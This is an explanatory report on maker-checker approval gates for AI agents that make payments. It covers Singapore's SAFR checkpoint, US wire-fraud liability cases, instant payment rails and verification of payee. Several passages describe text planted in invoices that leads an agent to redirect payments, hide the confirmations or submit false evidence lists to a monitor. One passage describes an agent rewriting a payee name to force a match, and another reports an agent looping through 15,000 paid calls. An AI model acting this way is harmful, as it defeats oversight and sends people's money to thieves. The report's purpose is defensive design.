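A rejection should end the request. The agent may submit a corrected version, but the gate should link it to the original and show the next checker the reason for the rejection. Otherwise, an agent that keeps resubmitting the request with small changes will eventually reach a checker who is too rushed to notice the problem.

Some automations carry out an action even after it has been rejected. Deng and colleagues tested public workflows from n8n, a tool in which users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. In 59 workflows they could compare the effects of approving and rejecting the same action, and in four of them the action went ahead after a rejection. Three of the four never checked the decision. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would pass an inspection that checked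 only for the presence of an approval step, so a bank should test its gate by rejecting actions and confirming that no money moves.

Most public n8n workflows that use language models have no human approval step. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined the designs of 6,003 such workflows and found a person between the model and an outside action in 167 of them, or 2.78%. The share is somewhat higher, 3.9%, among the 4,268 workflows in which the researchers could trace a path from the model to an outside action.

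The count could be too high or too low. The researchers required explicit signs of approval, such as the phrase "wait for approval", so they may have missed some. They also counted a workflow as human-gated if any of its paths had an approval step, though another path might have bypassed it. More importantly, these are publicly shared templates, many of them for drafting emails or social media posts. The count suggests what a developer is likely to copy when starting out, but it doesn't measure how many bank payments go out unapproved.

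An approved action can also fail to happen. In Deng and colleagues' main test, three models left 7 of 300 approved retail tasks unfinished, though none carried out a rejected one. The frameworks that run the agents did worse in some configurations. CrewAI, for example, recorded approvals but failed to resume certain paused steps, so 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. These results came from repeating a few dozen tasks under chosen conditions, so they do not mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals. The researchers' repair to its code fixed every case. For a bank, a lost approval delays a payment at best. At worst, the bank pays twice, because a clerk notices that a contractor is unpaid and enters the invoice again before somebody restarts the stuck process.

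A bank needs to decide in advance what happens when no checker answers a request in time. In one of the n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues describe, an approved post goes out, a rejected one goes to a separate step, and an unanswered one goes to a manager. A bank can do the same with payments, provided that it never treats silence as approval. In a published control list, the software vendor LatticeFlow AI recommends denying an action when approvers are unreachable or no approval policy exists. A supplier or a tax authority may charge for late payment if the bank denies a payment this way. The bank can reduce these charges by naming deputy checkers and alerting them well before the payment deadline.

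Retries are harder because the outcome of the first attempt may be unknown. If the gate sends the $18,400 and the connection drops before a reply arrives, sending it again could pay the contractor twice, while giving up could leave the contractor unpaid. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every attempt. If the receiving system has already processed a payment with that key, it returns the first result instead of paying again. *Guarded Commits* derives the key from the approval record, so one approval can produce only one payment, provided the receiving system honors such keys. If it doesn't, an employee has to find out whether the first payment went through before anyone tries again.

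The gate should manage retries, because an agent may not stop on its own. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's agent was reconciling its ledger when a corrupted record made one of the agent's tools fail. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 in computing charges and disrupted live transactions. The agent could also write directly to the billing databases, so an approval step elsewhere would not have contained it.

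### Singapore's SAFR paper

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), worked with banks and technology firms on a general design for such gates. It published the design, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), on July 3, 2026. SAFR places a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

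Fintech News Singapore lists four components. Agent identity establishes which registered agent is making the request. A controls repository holds the rules, and a disposition engine applies them to determine the outcome. An audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the result in a form that reveals tampering. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) names the four possible outcomes, which correspond roughly to the tiers used here.

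| SAFR outcome | What happens to the payment | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Execute | It goes out | 0 |
| Observe | It goes out, flagged for monitoring | 1 |
| Escalate | It waits for a person | 2 or 3 |
| Deny | It does not go out | None |

The engine weighs reversibility, financial size, customer impact, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is. The last factor would let the gate apply stricter checks to the first payment to a new contractor than to the twelfth. Some controls are fixed rules, such as exposure limits. Others, such as those that assess the quality of the agent's evidence, can be probabilistic. A bank would be wise to let a probabilistic control add an approval requirement but never remove one.

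Boksic also reports the paper's complaint that escalation today often means "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record. In SAFR, the agent instead submits a "governance envelope", which includes the proposed action and a list of the tools it used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. The paper acknowledges that planted instructions could lead an agent to submit a false but consistent list. Boksic proposes comparing the list with an independent record of the agent's traffic. His company sells software that keeps such records, but the argument is still sound, for the same reason that a checker should open the invoice instead of relying on the clerk's entry.

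According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, where agents execute routine transactions within set mandates. The paper's examples come from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. These pilots are evidence that firms can fit a checkpoint into real workflows, but the examples don't show how many bad payments the checkpoint stopped or missed. In the payment pilots, SAFR is largely meant to let routine transactions through without a person, so it is more a way of deciding when maker-checker applies than a form of it.

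SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. MAS doesn't run it as a service, so each bank has to build or buy the parts. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that a new Future of Finance Institute will support further pilots and sandbox tests.

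A bank can connect its agents to SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the calls that an existing agent makes to other systems. Native integration gives the checker more information, since the record can include the agent's evidence, but it offers little protection if the payment system also accepts requests without a record. A gateway doesn't rely on the agent to report its actions, but it can check only the calls that pass through it, and a call usually contains the account number but not the reason for choosing it. A bank could reasonably use both, with the gateway refusing any payment that arrives without a record.

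## Dual authorization of wire transfers

A wire transfer sends a payment from one bank account to another, usually for a large sum and often with no reliable way to get it back. Companies therefore commonly require two people to authorize a wire. The company's staff approve the wire, and its bank carries it out. If a thief gets a false wire through, whether the company or the bank absorbs the loss under US law depends largely on the security procedure they had agreed to use.

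### From the clerk's screen to the supplier's bank

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $250,000. An administrator at the company has set each employee's entitlements in the bank's online portal. These specify which accounts the employee may use, up to what amount, and whether the employee may create or approve wires. A clerk (the initiator) enters the wire, and the portal sends it to the bank after the treasurer (the approver) checks and approves it. Anyone who can edit entitlements can give one person both roles, so changes to entitlements should also require two people.

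The bank checks that the order arrived with valid credentials. It may also make a callback, in which an employee phones the company to confirm the payee and the amount. The employee has to use a number already on file because a forged request can list the thief's own number. The bank then releases the wire into a payment network such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire.

When a bank sends its own wire through another bank, one operator at the sending bank creates the message and another approves it. The receiving bank gets an authenticated message but can't tell whether two people actually reviewed it.

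The company can cancel the wire on its own only until the bank accepts the order, usually by executing it, and instant payments leave even less time. After that, cancelling generally needs the bank's agreement, and recovering money from the supplier's bank needs that bank's cooperation too. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) also requires the cancellation to pass the agreed security procedure unless the bank waives it. A company that needs two people to send a wire may therefore need two people to cancel one. It should find out whether it does before an agent submits a suspicious wire while the treasurer is unavailable.

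### Who bears the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial wires and many business payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for batched payments. Every state has adopted this model law in nearly identical form. A separate federal statute covers consumers' electronic transfers. When a wire is disputed, a court works through up to five steps.

1. The bank starts with the loss. If the order was not the customer's, the bank must refund the money with interest.
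2. The customer bears the loss if it authorized the order, or if agency law, the body of rules on when one person's acts bind another, makes the order binding on it.
3. If the order was unauthorized, the court considers whether the bank and customer had agreed on a security procedure and whether it was commercially reasonable. The judge weighs the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
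4. The bank must prove that it accepted the order in good faith and complied with the procedure and with any recorded instruction restricting payments. If it does, the order binds the customer "whether or not authorized".
5. The customer can still return the loss to the bank by proving that the breach did not come from its side.

The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026) contains the current wording of section 4A-202, which covers steps 2 to 4. The last step comes from section 4A-203, in the Minnesota Legislature's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. The customer must show that the order was not caused by anyone it entrusted with payments, or by anyone who got into its systems or obtained the necessary information from a source it controlled. This applies whether or not the customer was at fault, so the customer fails the test if a thief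 tricked the clerk into revealing a password.

A bank can't avoid these steps with a contract term that makes the customer responsible for every password-protected order, because section 4A-202 mostly bars the parties from varying its rules. But the section does treat a weaker procedure as commercially reasonable if the bank offered a commercially reasonable one and the customer refused it and agreed in a record to be bound by orders sent under the weaker one.

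### A customer that declined dual control

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* in 2014. The case involved a Missouri company that held money for property buyers. BancorpSouth offered its customers passwords, software that recognized their computers, daily transfer limits and dual control, which required a second user to approve each wire. Choice Escrow declined the limits and dual control and signed a waiver.

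In November 2009, after reading about a phishing scam, Choice Escrow asked whether the bank could limit wires sent abroad. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. Choice Escrow declined again because one employee was often alone in the office, which would make dual control difficult "unless we all shared pass words". A virus later captured an employee's password and let a thief imitate the employee's computer. On March 17, 2010, the thief wired $440,000 to Cyprus.

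The court put the loss on Choice Escrow. It found dual control suitable because one employee could create a wire in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. The employee who was often alone wasn't an authorized user. The court also revived the bank's claim for attorney's fees, so refusing dual control could cost the company more than the stolen money.

The court rejected Choice Escrow's argument that a reasonable procedure must include a person reviewing every order for irregularities. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking customers, and its employees only routed orders that had already passed the automated checks. The fraudulent wire's memo line mentioned equipment, an odd purchase for an escrow company, but the court did not expect the bank's staff to notice. A company that lets an agent prepare wires therefore shouldn't count on bank staff to catch a strange one.

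### A bank that ignored its own warnings

The bank did worse in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (1st Cir. 2012). Over seven days in May 2009, thieves used an employee's credentials to send six ACH payments totalling $588,851.26 from the account of Patco, a Maine builder. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, and Patco lost the remaining $345,444.43.

The bank's software scored each transaction for risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214, but the first theft scored 790, partly because it came from an unknown computer. Nobody at the bank was reading the scores. A score above 750 only triggered the user's security questions, which the bank had already set to appear for every payment above $1. Patco's staff therefore typed the answers often, which gave any password-stealing software on their computers many chances to record those answers.

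The First Circuit held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It reversed the judgment for the bank and sent the case back to the lower court, leaving open what duties Patco might have had. Dual control played no part in its reasoning. Neither decision obliges a bank to require two approvers, although *Choice Escrow* gives a bank a strong reason to offer dual control and to keep the signed waiver if a customer refuses it.

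### Examiners' guidance and the 2022 amendments

Both courts used 2005 guidance on online authentication from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates the US bank regulators. The guidance treats a password alone as inadequate for high-risk transactions and recommends multifactor authentication, layered security or other suitable controls. Multifactor authentication differs from dual control because one person can supply all the factors, as when a treasurer enters a password and then a code from a physical token.

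A 2011 supplement to the 2005 guidance named dual customer authorization through different devices as one possible layer of security. The 2021 guidance that replaced both documents focuses on multifactor authentication and layered controls. Examiners therefore have reason to favor dual control, but the guidance doesn't require it in every case. Following the guidance also doesn't guarantee that a bank will win in court. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) notes that the technology Patco's bank chose fully complied with the 2005 guidance.

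The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code kept the five steps but changed some details. According to the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025), the new definition took effect in New York on June 3, 2026. A security procedure may now expressly impose duties on the customer as well as the bank. Requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. A bank that identifies an agent only by the server it runs on therefore has no security procedure in the legal sense.

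The official comments, which the Maine Legislature reproduces, may matter more in practice. Under them, a procedure's reasonableness depends on the circumstances when the bank processes the order, so a procedure that was adequate when the parties signed their agreement can become inadequate as technology changes or as the bank learns more about the customer. The comments also define good faith as fair dealing, not the absence of negligence. A bank has no duty to investigate suspicious activity unless it agreed to, but it may lack good faith if it knows that somebody has infiltrated a customer's operations and keeps accepting orders without any assurance that the customer has fixed the problem.

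It is unclear how much this weakens *Patco*. A bank could now argue that it never agreed to read the risk scores. But the First Circuit based its decision on an unreasonable procedure, not on bad faith, and under the comments, a procedure below prevailing standards of good banking practice should still fail.

### An agent in the sender's office

The drafting committee began work in 2019 with artificial intelligence on its list of technologies to consider, but the amended sections on payment orders contain no rule for AI agents. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists Article 4A, agency law and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as relevant to whether a user authorized an agent's payment, but doesn't resolve the question. That act recognizes automated "electronic agents" but excludes transactions to the extent that Article 4A governs them, so it helps mainly by analogy.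 The UK is also undecided. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by AI agents.

Suppose planted text in an invoice leads the manufacturer's agent to wire the $250,000 to a thief. The table shows whether the company or its bank would likely bear the loss under three arrangements.

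| Arrangement | Was the order authorized? | Did two independent parties act? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent creates the wire, treasurer approves it | Yes, by the treasurer | Yes, if the treasurer checks independent evidence | The company (largely settled) |
| Agent uses an employee's login | Unclear if the agent exceeded its instructions | Only if somebody else approves | Probably the company (partly inference) |
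| One agent creates the wire, another approves it | Unclear if the agents exceeded their instructions | Two user IDs, but perhaps one shared mistake | Probably the company (inference) |

When a company's treasurer approves a wire transfer entered by an AI agent, the agent's legal status hardly matters. The treasurer had authority to send the money, and being deceived by a thief doesn't remove that authority. Dual authorization mainly establishes who sent an order, so it does little to stop an authorized person from sending a bad one. The company and the bank can also agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as duplicate wires, and the bank may bear some of the loss if it doesn't follow that procedure. The company might have a claim against the agent's vendor, depending on their contract.

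An AI agent that logs in as an employee creates more doubt. American lawyers usually treat software as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent. If the company told the tool to pay a particular supplier, that payment looks like the company's own act. If the tool pays a stranger, a court could compare the tool to a malfunctioning machine or to an employee who exceeded a spending limit, and the choice could change the answer at step 2.

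The company would probably lose anyway, because the bank can rely on the security procedure even for an unauthorized order. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes this as largely settled. In the law firm's view, a user who gives credentials to a third party, whether human or AI, is responsible for what the third party does with them, unless the bank breached its own procedures or had notice that the user had revoked the credentials. That is a fair reading of Article 4A, but no court decision on an AI agent supports it yet, and most of Goodwin's discussion concerns consumer payments.

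At step 5, the company might argue from the literal wording of Section 4A-203 that no person with access caused the wire, but this would probably fail. The section refers to an order caused by "a person", whose definition in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* (2022) covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities. An AI agent is none of these. However, the section also covers indirect causes, and here an employee gave the agent the login and a thief wrote the text that misdirected it.

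The company has a better argument under *Patco*. It could attack the procedure as unreasonable if the bank's software flagged an unfamiliar computer logging in as the treasurer at 3 a.m., and the bank had a system for acting on such warnings but didn't use it. The company could also give the bank a list of permitted payees. Under the official comments, the bank must follow that list if it wants to hold the company to an unauthorized order. If the agent can't edit the list, it is useful protection even without a lawsuit.

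An AI agent that uses one employee's login doesn't necessarily defeat dual control, since a different employee can still approve the wire. But if the agent also has the approver's login, the bank's records will list two people as handling the payment even though neither looked at it. An employee of Choice Escrow saw the same problem with shared passwords in 2009.

Giving two agents separate IDs at least makes the record accurate, but the agents may not be independent. The Eighth Circuit valued dual control partly because two employees at one company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. It estimated that one in every few thousand people who receive a malicious email will click the link. At 1 in 3,000, two independent employees would both be fooled about once in 9 million attempts. Two copies of the same model reading the same invoice could both be fooled nearly as often as one, so the second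 approval would add almost no protection against text planted in the invoice. The second approval could still stop a thief who stole one agent's credential if the company kept the other credential where the thief couldn't reach it.

If the two agents also share an administrator, they are close to being a single identity. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns against letting one AI identity create vendors, approve invoices and release payments.

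If a bank knows that both users are copies of one agent, a court applying Article 4A could consider that fact about the customer when deciding whether the procedure was still reasonable. The bank therefore has a reason to care about this, apart from the larger question of whether software should count as an approver at all. A cautious bank would offer a procedure with a human approver and get a signed refusal from any company that prefers two agents, which would put that company in much the same position as Choice Escrow.

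### An agent on the bank's side

The bank can bear the loss if its own AI agent makes the mistake. Under the official comments, a bank is responsible for employees who test incoming orders, and it has not complied with the procedure if an employee omits a required step. The same should hold if the bank assigns callbacks to an AI agent that marks one as complete without making the call, though this is an inference too.

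Replacing fixed software with an agent could also make good faith harder to prove. In *Choice Escrow*, the Eighth Circuit took a narrow view of good faith because the bank's procedure left nothing to employees' judgment. An agent that decides which wires are unusual enough to need a callback exercises something like judgment, and a customer's lawyer would ask why it let a particular wire through. A fixed rule, such as a callback for every first payment to a new payee, is easier to defend.

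### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

The thieves had valid operator credentials, so their messages appeared to come from the bank's own staff. A rule requiring one operator to create a message and another to approve it offers no protection once a thief can log in as both. The thieves' software also deleted traces of the messages and interfered with the printer that produced paper confirmations. The thieves acted just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend, which gave them more time before anyone understood what had happened.

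The Eighth Circuit reasoned that dual control had a second benefit, because a thief with only one login would leave a pending wire in the queue, where employees would see that nobody at the company had created it. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank also removed that kind of warning. Patco did get warnings, but they came late. Its bank mailed notices when some of the stolen payments bounced, and the first reached one of the company's principals six days after the thefts began.

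An AI agent could hide evidence of a fraudulent wire without any malware. Many companies would like an agent to read the treasury mailbox, match the bank's confirmations to invoices and file them. If that agent also prepares wires, an attacker could plant instructions in an invoice to change the account number and then archive the confirmation as routine. The treasurer might not learn of the theft until the real supplier complained. The company should have the bank send confirmations directly to a person through a channel the agent can't read or alter, and keep the approver's credential on a device the agent can't use.

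## Instant payments that cannot be recalled

Instant payment networks move money to the payee's account within seconds at any hour, and the payment is then final. They include FedNow and RTP in the United States, SEPA Instant for payments in euros, and Faster Payments in the UK. An AI agent can send a payment at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody is at work to notice a mistake.

### From order to finality

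The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) divide a payment into four stages.

1. The payer's bank sends FedNow a message containing the payment details. FedNow checks its signature, format and amount.
2. FedNow passes the message to the payee's bank, which accepts or rejects it.
3. If the payee's bank accepts, FedNow debits one bank and credits the other. The payment is now final.
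4. FedNow notifies both banks, and the payee's bank makes the money available within a few seconds.

FedNow rejects any payment that hasn't settled within 20 seconds, so in practice software has to make all these decisions. It also rejects messages dated in the future, so a company can't submit a payment on Friday and have the network hold it until Monday. If the payer's bank receives no response, it should wait at least 25 seconds before checking the payment's status, and an agent that submits a new payment sooner could pay twice.

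The payee's bank can pause a payment by accepting it without posting it to the payee's account. It then generally has until midnight on the next business day to investigate whether the payee is allowed to receive the money. But the payment has already settled between the banks, and a payer who has second thoughts can't demand this pause.

RTP follows a similar sequence, according to Corporate One (2020). The payee's bank must release the money immediately unless it has a risk or compliance reason to wait, according to *The Evolution of Bank Payments* (2024). For euro payments, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) gives the banks ten seconds from when the payer's bank receives the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account. Faster Payments usually take seconds, and at most two hours, according to HSBC Innovation Banking's *Faster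 Payments*.

| Rail | Time to reach the payee | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|
| FedNow | Seconds, with a 20-second limit on settlement | $10 million, but $100,000 unless the bank changes its setting |
| RTP | Seconds | $10 million |
| SEPA Instant | 10 seconds | No general limit in the regulation, but customers can set their own |
| Faster Payments | Usually seconds, at most two hours | £1 million, but banks can set lower limits |

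The RTP limit comes from The Clearing House's *Always Ready. The RTP Network, Trusted by Financial Institutions Nationwide*, and the UK limit from Pay.UK's *Transaction limits*. FedNow's limit was $1 million until November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025). Companies are using the higher limits. Mastercard, which supplies technology to RTP, reports that the average RTP payment rose from $842 in January 2025 to more than $4,200 by April 2026. A $250,000 supplier payment that once had to go by wire can now go by RTP or FedNow, if the company's bank allows it.

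### Revoking, returning and reimbursing

A payer revokes a payment by withdrawing the order before the bank carries it out. On an instant rail, this is possible only while the payment is still waiting at the paying company or its bank.

After that, the payer's bank can ask for the money back. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023) explains that the payee's bank must normally answer an RTP return request within ten banking days, or longer in fraud cases, but can refuse. The payer's bank can't then ask again about the same payment. FedNow has a similar procedure. A supplier that received a duplicate payment will probably cooperate, but a thief can empty the account long before the answer is due.

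Reimbursement shifts the loss to someone else without recovering the money. In the UK, according to Freshfields, the payer's provider must usually reimburse a consumer whom a fraudster tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, and the payee's provider covers half the cost. The scheme is designed for consumers, so a manufacturer whose agent paid a thief shouldn't count on it. In the US, the rules for commercial wires also largely determine who bears a company's loss on an instant payment.

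### Moving the check ahead of the order

European banks have already tried to fit human review into instant payments. They used to screen the payer and payee of each transfer against EU sanctions lists. Their software flagged a very large number of payments, most of them innocent, and the banks rejected them because staff couldn't investigate within seconds. An EU regulation now requires banks to check their own customers against the asset-freeze lists at least once a day and bars them from repeating that check during an instant payment.

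Approval of an agent's payments must likewise come before the bank receives the order. The ten seconds start when the payer's bank receives it, so a payment can wait indefinitely for a checker in the company's own software. If the payment waits in the bank's portal instead, the contract should treat the order as received only when the second person approves it.

A bank whose agent processes customers' instant payments has less freedom, because the orders have already arrived. The agent can refuse a payment but can't queue it for an employee to review. If the customer and the bank agree on a later execution time, the regulation treats the order as received at that time. This leaves time for a review, though the company should find out how late it can still cancel.

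### Three hundred payments on a Friday evening

Suppose a US manufacturer's agent queues 300 instant payments, worth $1.2 million in total, at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Of these, 280 are for $2,000 each and 20 are for $32,000 each. Fifteen of the payments, including one for $32,000, go to accounts the company has never paid.

Ten of the 300 payments are wrong. Text planted in the invoices led the agent to send six of them, including the large one, to a thief's new accounts. Those six total $42,000. The other four pay $2,000 invoices that the company had already paid that month. One checker is on duty until 10 p.m. and returns on Monday, working from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. The checker needs three minutes per payment and, on a generous assumption, catches every error in the payments they open.

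If nobody has to approve the payments, all 300 could be final before the checker finishes reading the first invoice, and the company would have sent $50,000 that it shouldn't have.

Approving the payments one by one takes 15 hours in total. The checker reviews 80 on Friday and 160 on Monday, and releases the last one at noon on Tuesday. No wrong payment goes out, but some suppliers wait nearly four days for a payment meant to be instant.

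The checker could instead approve the batch as a whole after spending 20 minutes comparing its invoice numbers and total with the ledger. This catches the four duplicates, provided the agent doesn't maintain the ledger. The redirected payments have the right supplier names, amounts and invoice numbers, so the thief still gets $42,000. The checker also can't stop the batch after releasing it. In the EU, for example, a bank must start splitting a batch of instant payments immediately and send each payment as soon as it is separated.

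The agent's mandate can also serve as advance approval for any payment that meets its conditions. Suppose the company has approved a list of suppliers and their account numbers, and limits each supplier to one payment a month up to a set amount. The gate releases the payments that fit and holds the 15 to new accounts, the four duplicates, and 11 genuine second invoices for $2,000 each. The checker finishes reviewing these 30 by 7:30 p.m., and no wrong payment is sent. The agent could still overpay an approved supplier, up to the maximum.

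Freshfields describes a looser version, a pre-funded "AI wallet" from which an agent can spend up to a cap without asking each time. The cap limits how much a thief can steal, but not who gets paid. A mandate should limit both the amount and the payees. Because one mandate can release hundreds of payments, its approvers should review it as carefully as a single payment of the full amount it permits.

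A simpler rule is to hold only first payments to new accounts. The checker then opens 15 payments and finishes at 6:45 p.m. The duplicates still go out, but they go to real suppliers, who may well deduct the $8,000 from their next invoices.

Finally, the company could send every payment above $10,000 by a slower rail, such as an ACH batch that its bank will transmit on Monday morning and can cancel until then. A wire would not allow this. The checker reviews the 20 large payments in an hour and cancels the one to the thief, but the other nine wrong payments, worth $18,000, have already gone by the instant rail.

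| Design | Payments opened | Last payment leaves | Wrong payments sent | Total sent without anyone opening the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 6 p.m. Friday | $50,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Approve each payment | 300 | Noon Tuesday | $0 | $0 |
| Approve the batch | 0 | 6:20 p.m. Friday | $42,000 | $1,192,000 |
| Mandate in advance | 30 | 7:30 p.m. Friday | $0 | $1,110,000 |
| Hold first payments | 15 | 6:45 p.m. Friday | $8,000 | $1,140,000 |
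| Slower rail above $10,000 | 20 | Monday morning | $18,000 | $560,000 |

The amounts in the fourth column depend on where the example puts the errors. Holding first payments does well here because the thief used new accounts, but it would miss an inflated invoice from a supplier the company pays every month. The last column is a better guide to what could go wrong on another Friday, and the slower rail does much better than the mandate in that column.

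The company could use the mandate and also hold every payment above $10,000 for the checker. The checker would then have 49 payments to open, which would take until 8:27 p.m. About $502,000 would still leave without anyone opening the invoices, but no payment in that group exceeds $2,000. A cap on total outflow could reduce that amount further. The slower rail would then be most useful on evenings when nobody is on duty.

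All of these designs except approving each payment individually release many payments at once, which may trigger the bank's fraud software. Freshfields notes that such software often treats a rapid burst of payments as a sign that somebody has taken over the account. The bank could give the software the agent's identity and original instructions so that it can recognize a normal Friday batch.

### Verification of payee

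The six redirected payments combined a real supplier's name with a thief's account number. Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer verification of payee, a free check for this mismatch. The European Union's regulation requires the check for ordinary euro transfers as well as instant ones. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 9, 2027 to offer it.

When someone enters a payment, the payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its records. For a company, some banks can check a tax number or other official identifier instead of the name. The payer's bank must do this check before letting the payer authorize the payment.

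A match means the name fits the account. A close match ("almost match" in the regulation) means there is a small difference, such as a missing accent or a trading name, and the bank shows the payer the name on the account. If there is no match, the bank warns that the money may go to somebody else. The check can also return no result, for example because the other bank's system is down, and a company should then treat the account as unverified. The bank must let the payer authorize the payment whatever the result, so the company has to decide which results will stop its agent.

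An agent could easily mishandle a close match, because the bank's reply contains the name that would produce a full match. Suppose the agent enters "Dupont Nettoyage" and the bank returns "Dupont Nettoyage Services". To finish its task, the agent might copy the longer name into the payment and run the check again. The second check would return a match without confirming that the account belongs to the intended payee. It could belong to a thief with a similarly named company.

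The agent should therefore not change the name, and the gate should hold the payment and show the checker both names. The checker can compare them with the signed contract or the company register, and phone the supplier on a number already on file. If the difference is harmless, staff can correct the supplier record under a separate approval so that next month's payment matches. The gate should get the name-check result directly from the bank. It should use the name in the supplier record for the check, since a forged invoice can contain a name chosen to match the thief's account.

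Business customers can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches. They may do so to avoid, for example, dozens of harmless close matches in a batch of 300, but this also removes the check from payments that a person may never open individually. A bank that has met its verification duties also isn't liable for a payment to the wrong account number.

In the US, FedNow has piloted a similar tool that lets a bank check the payee's account before sending money, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Chief Credits Bank Feedback for Momentum*. The Federal Reserve Banks also allow test payments of up to $1 to verify an account. A company could send one to a new supplier and phone to ask what amount arrived.

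### The UK's power to delay a payment

UK law gives a bank until the end of the next business day to get most payments to the payee's bank, even though Faster Payments can do it in seconds. Since October 30, 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has let banks take longer over suspicious payments. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the order. It can then delay the payment while it contacts the payer or others.

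If an order arrives on a Friday and there are no public holidays, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish those grounds and tell the payer, and until the end of Thursday to finish its enquiries. It must pay any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes ahead. The power covers only sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates.

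In the Friday example, the power could cover the redirected payments, because a thief planted the text that caused them. It wouldn't cover the duplicates, since those are honest mistakes. A bank also couldn't use it to hold every payment an agent prepares, because HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) rules out delaying whole categories of payments without grounds for suspicion. Larger companies can agree with their banks that these provisions won't apply to them, so a treasurer relying on a delay should read the contract first.

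### What waiting costs

HM Treasury links the growth of fraud partly to the speed of payments. In 2023, fraudsters tricked people in the UK into sending £459.7 million, and 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments. But Faster Payments is the normal way to make a bank transfer in the UK, so its share would be high even if speed made no difference.

Late payments also cause harm. A supplier that expected $32,000 on Friday may be unable to pay its staff, and someone waiting for an insurance payout may have nowhere to sleep that weekend. The UK rules make the bank pay interest and charges when it uses its power to delay, but they don't cover profit the customer missed because of the delay.

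A checker with a long queue can limit this damage by first opening the payments most urgent for the payee, instead of following the order in which the agent created them. Wages suit a mandate because the company knows the recipients, accounts and amounts before payday. Somebody can approve the list on Thursday, and the agent can pay everyone on Friday evening without waiting for the checker.

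## Changes to payee and customer records

An agent that pays wages or suppliers from an approved list needs the account numbers on that list to be right. Companies call such standing records master data because later transactions rely on them. If a thief gets a supplier's account number changed, the agent may keep paying the thief until the supplier complains.

An error in a payee record can lose more money than an error in a single payment because it affects every payment the agent makes to that payee until someone corrects it. If a manufacturer pays a supplier $32,000 every Friday and the supplier takes six weeks to complain, one altered account number costs $192,000.

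Each of those six payments would probably pass its own review. The supplier is familiar, the amount is normal, somebody ordered the goods, and the account number matches the record. A checker who opens the invoice might see the old account number, but staff have good reason to trust the record over the invoice. Invoices are easier to forge, and a thief with access to the supplier's email can alter them. A rule that holds first payments to new accounts works only if the gate tracks account numbers, since the supplier's name hasn't changed. In the EU, verification of payee may also catch the mismatch between name and account.

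### The supplier email

Criminals exploited this weakness long before companies had AI agents. In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into a business email account, or imitates one, to divert payments. In a common version, the criminal reads a supplier's correspondence, waits until a large invoice is nearly due, and then tells the customer's accounts payable team that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk updates the record, and the next payment goes to the criminal.

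Checking the sender's address doesn't reliably catch fraudulent changes to account details. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid an invoice for AU$900,000 sent from a supplier's genuine address. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details on the invoice. The firm's bank recovered most of the money.

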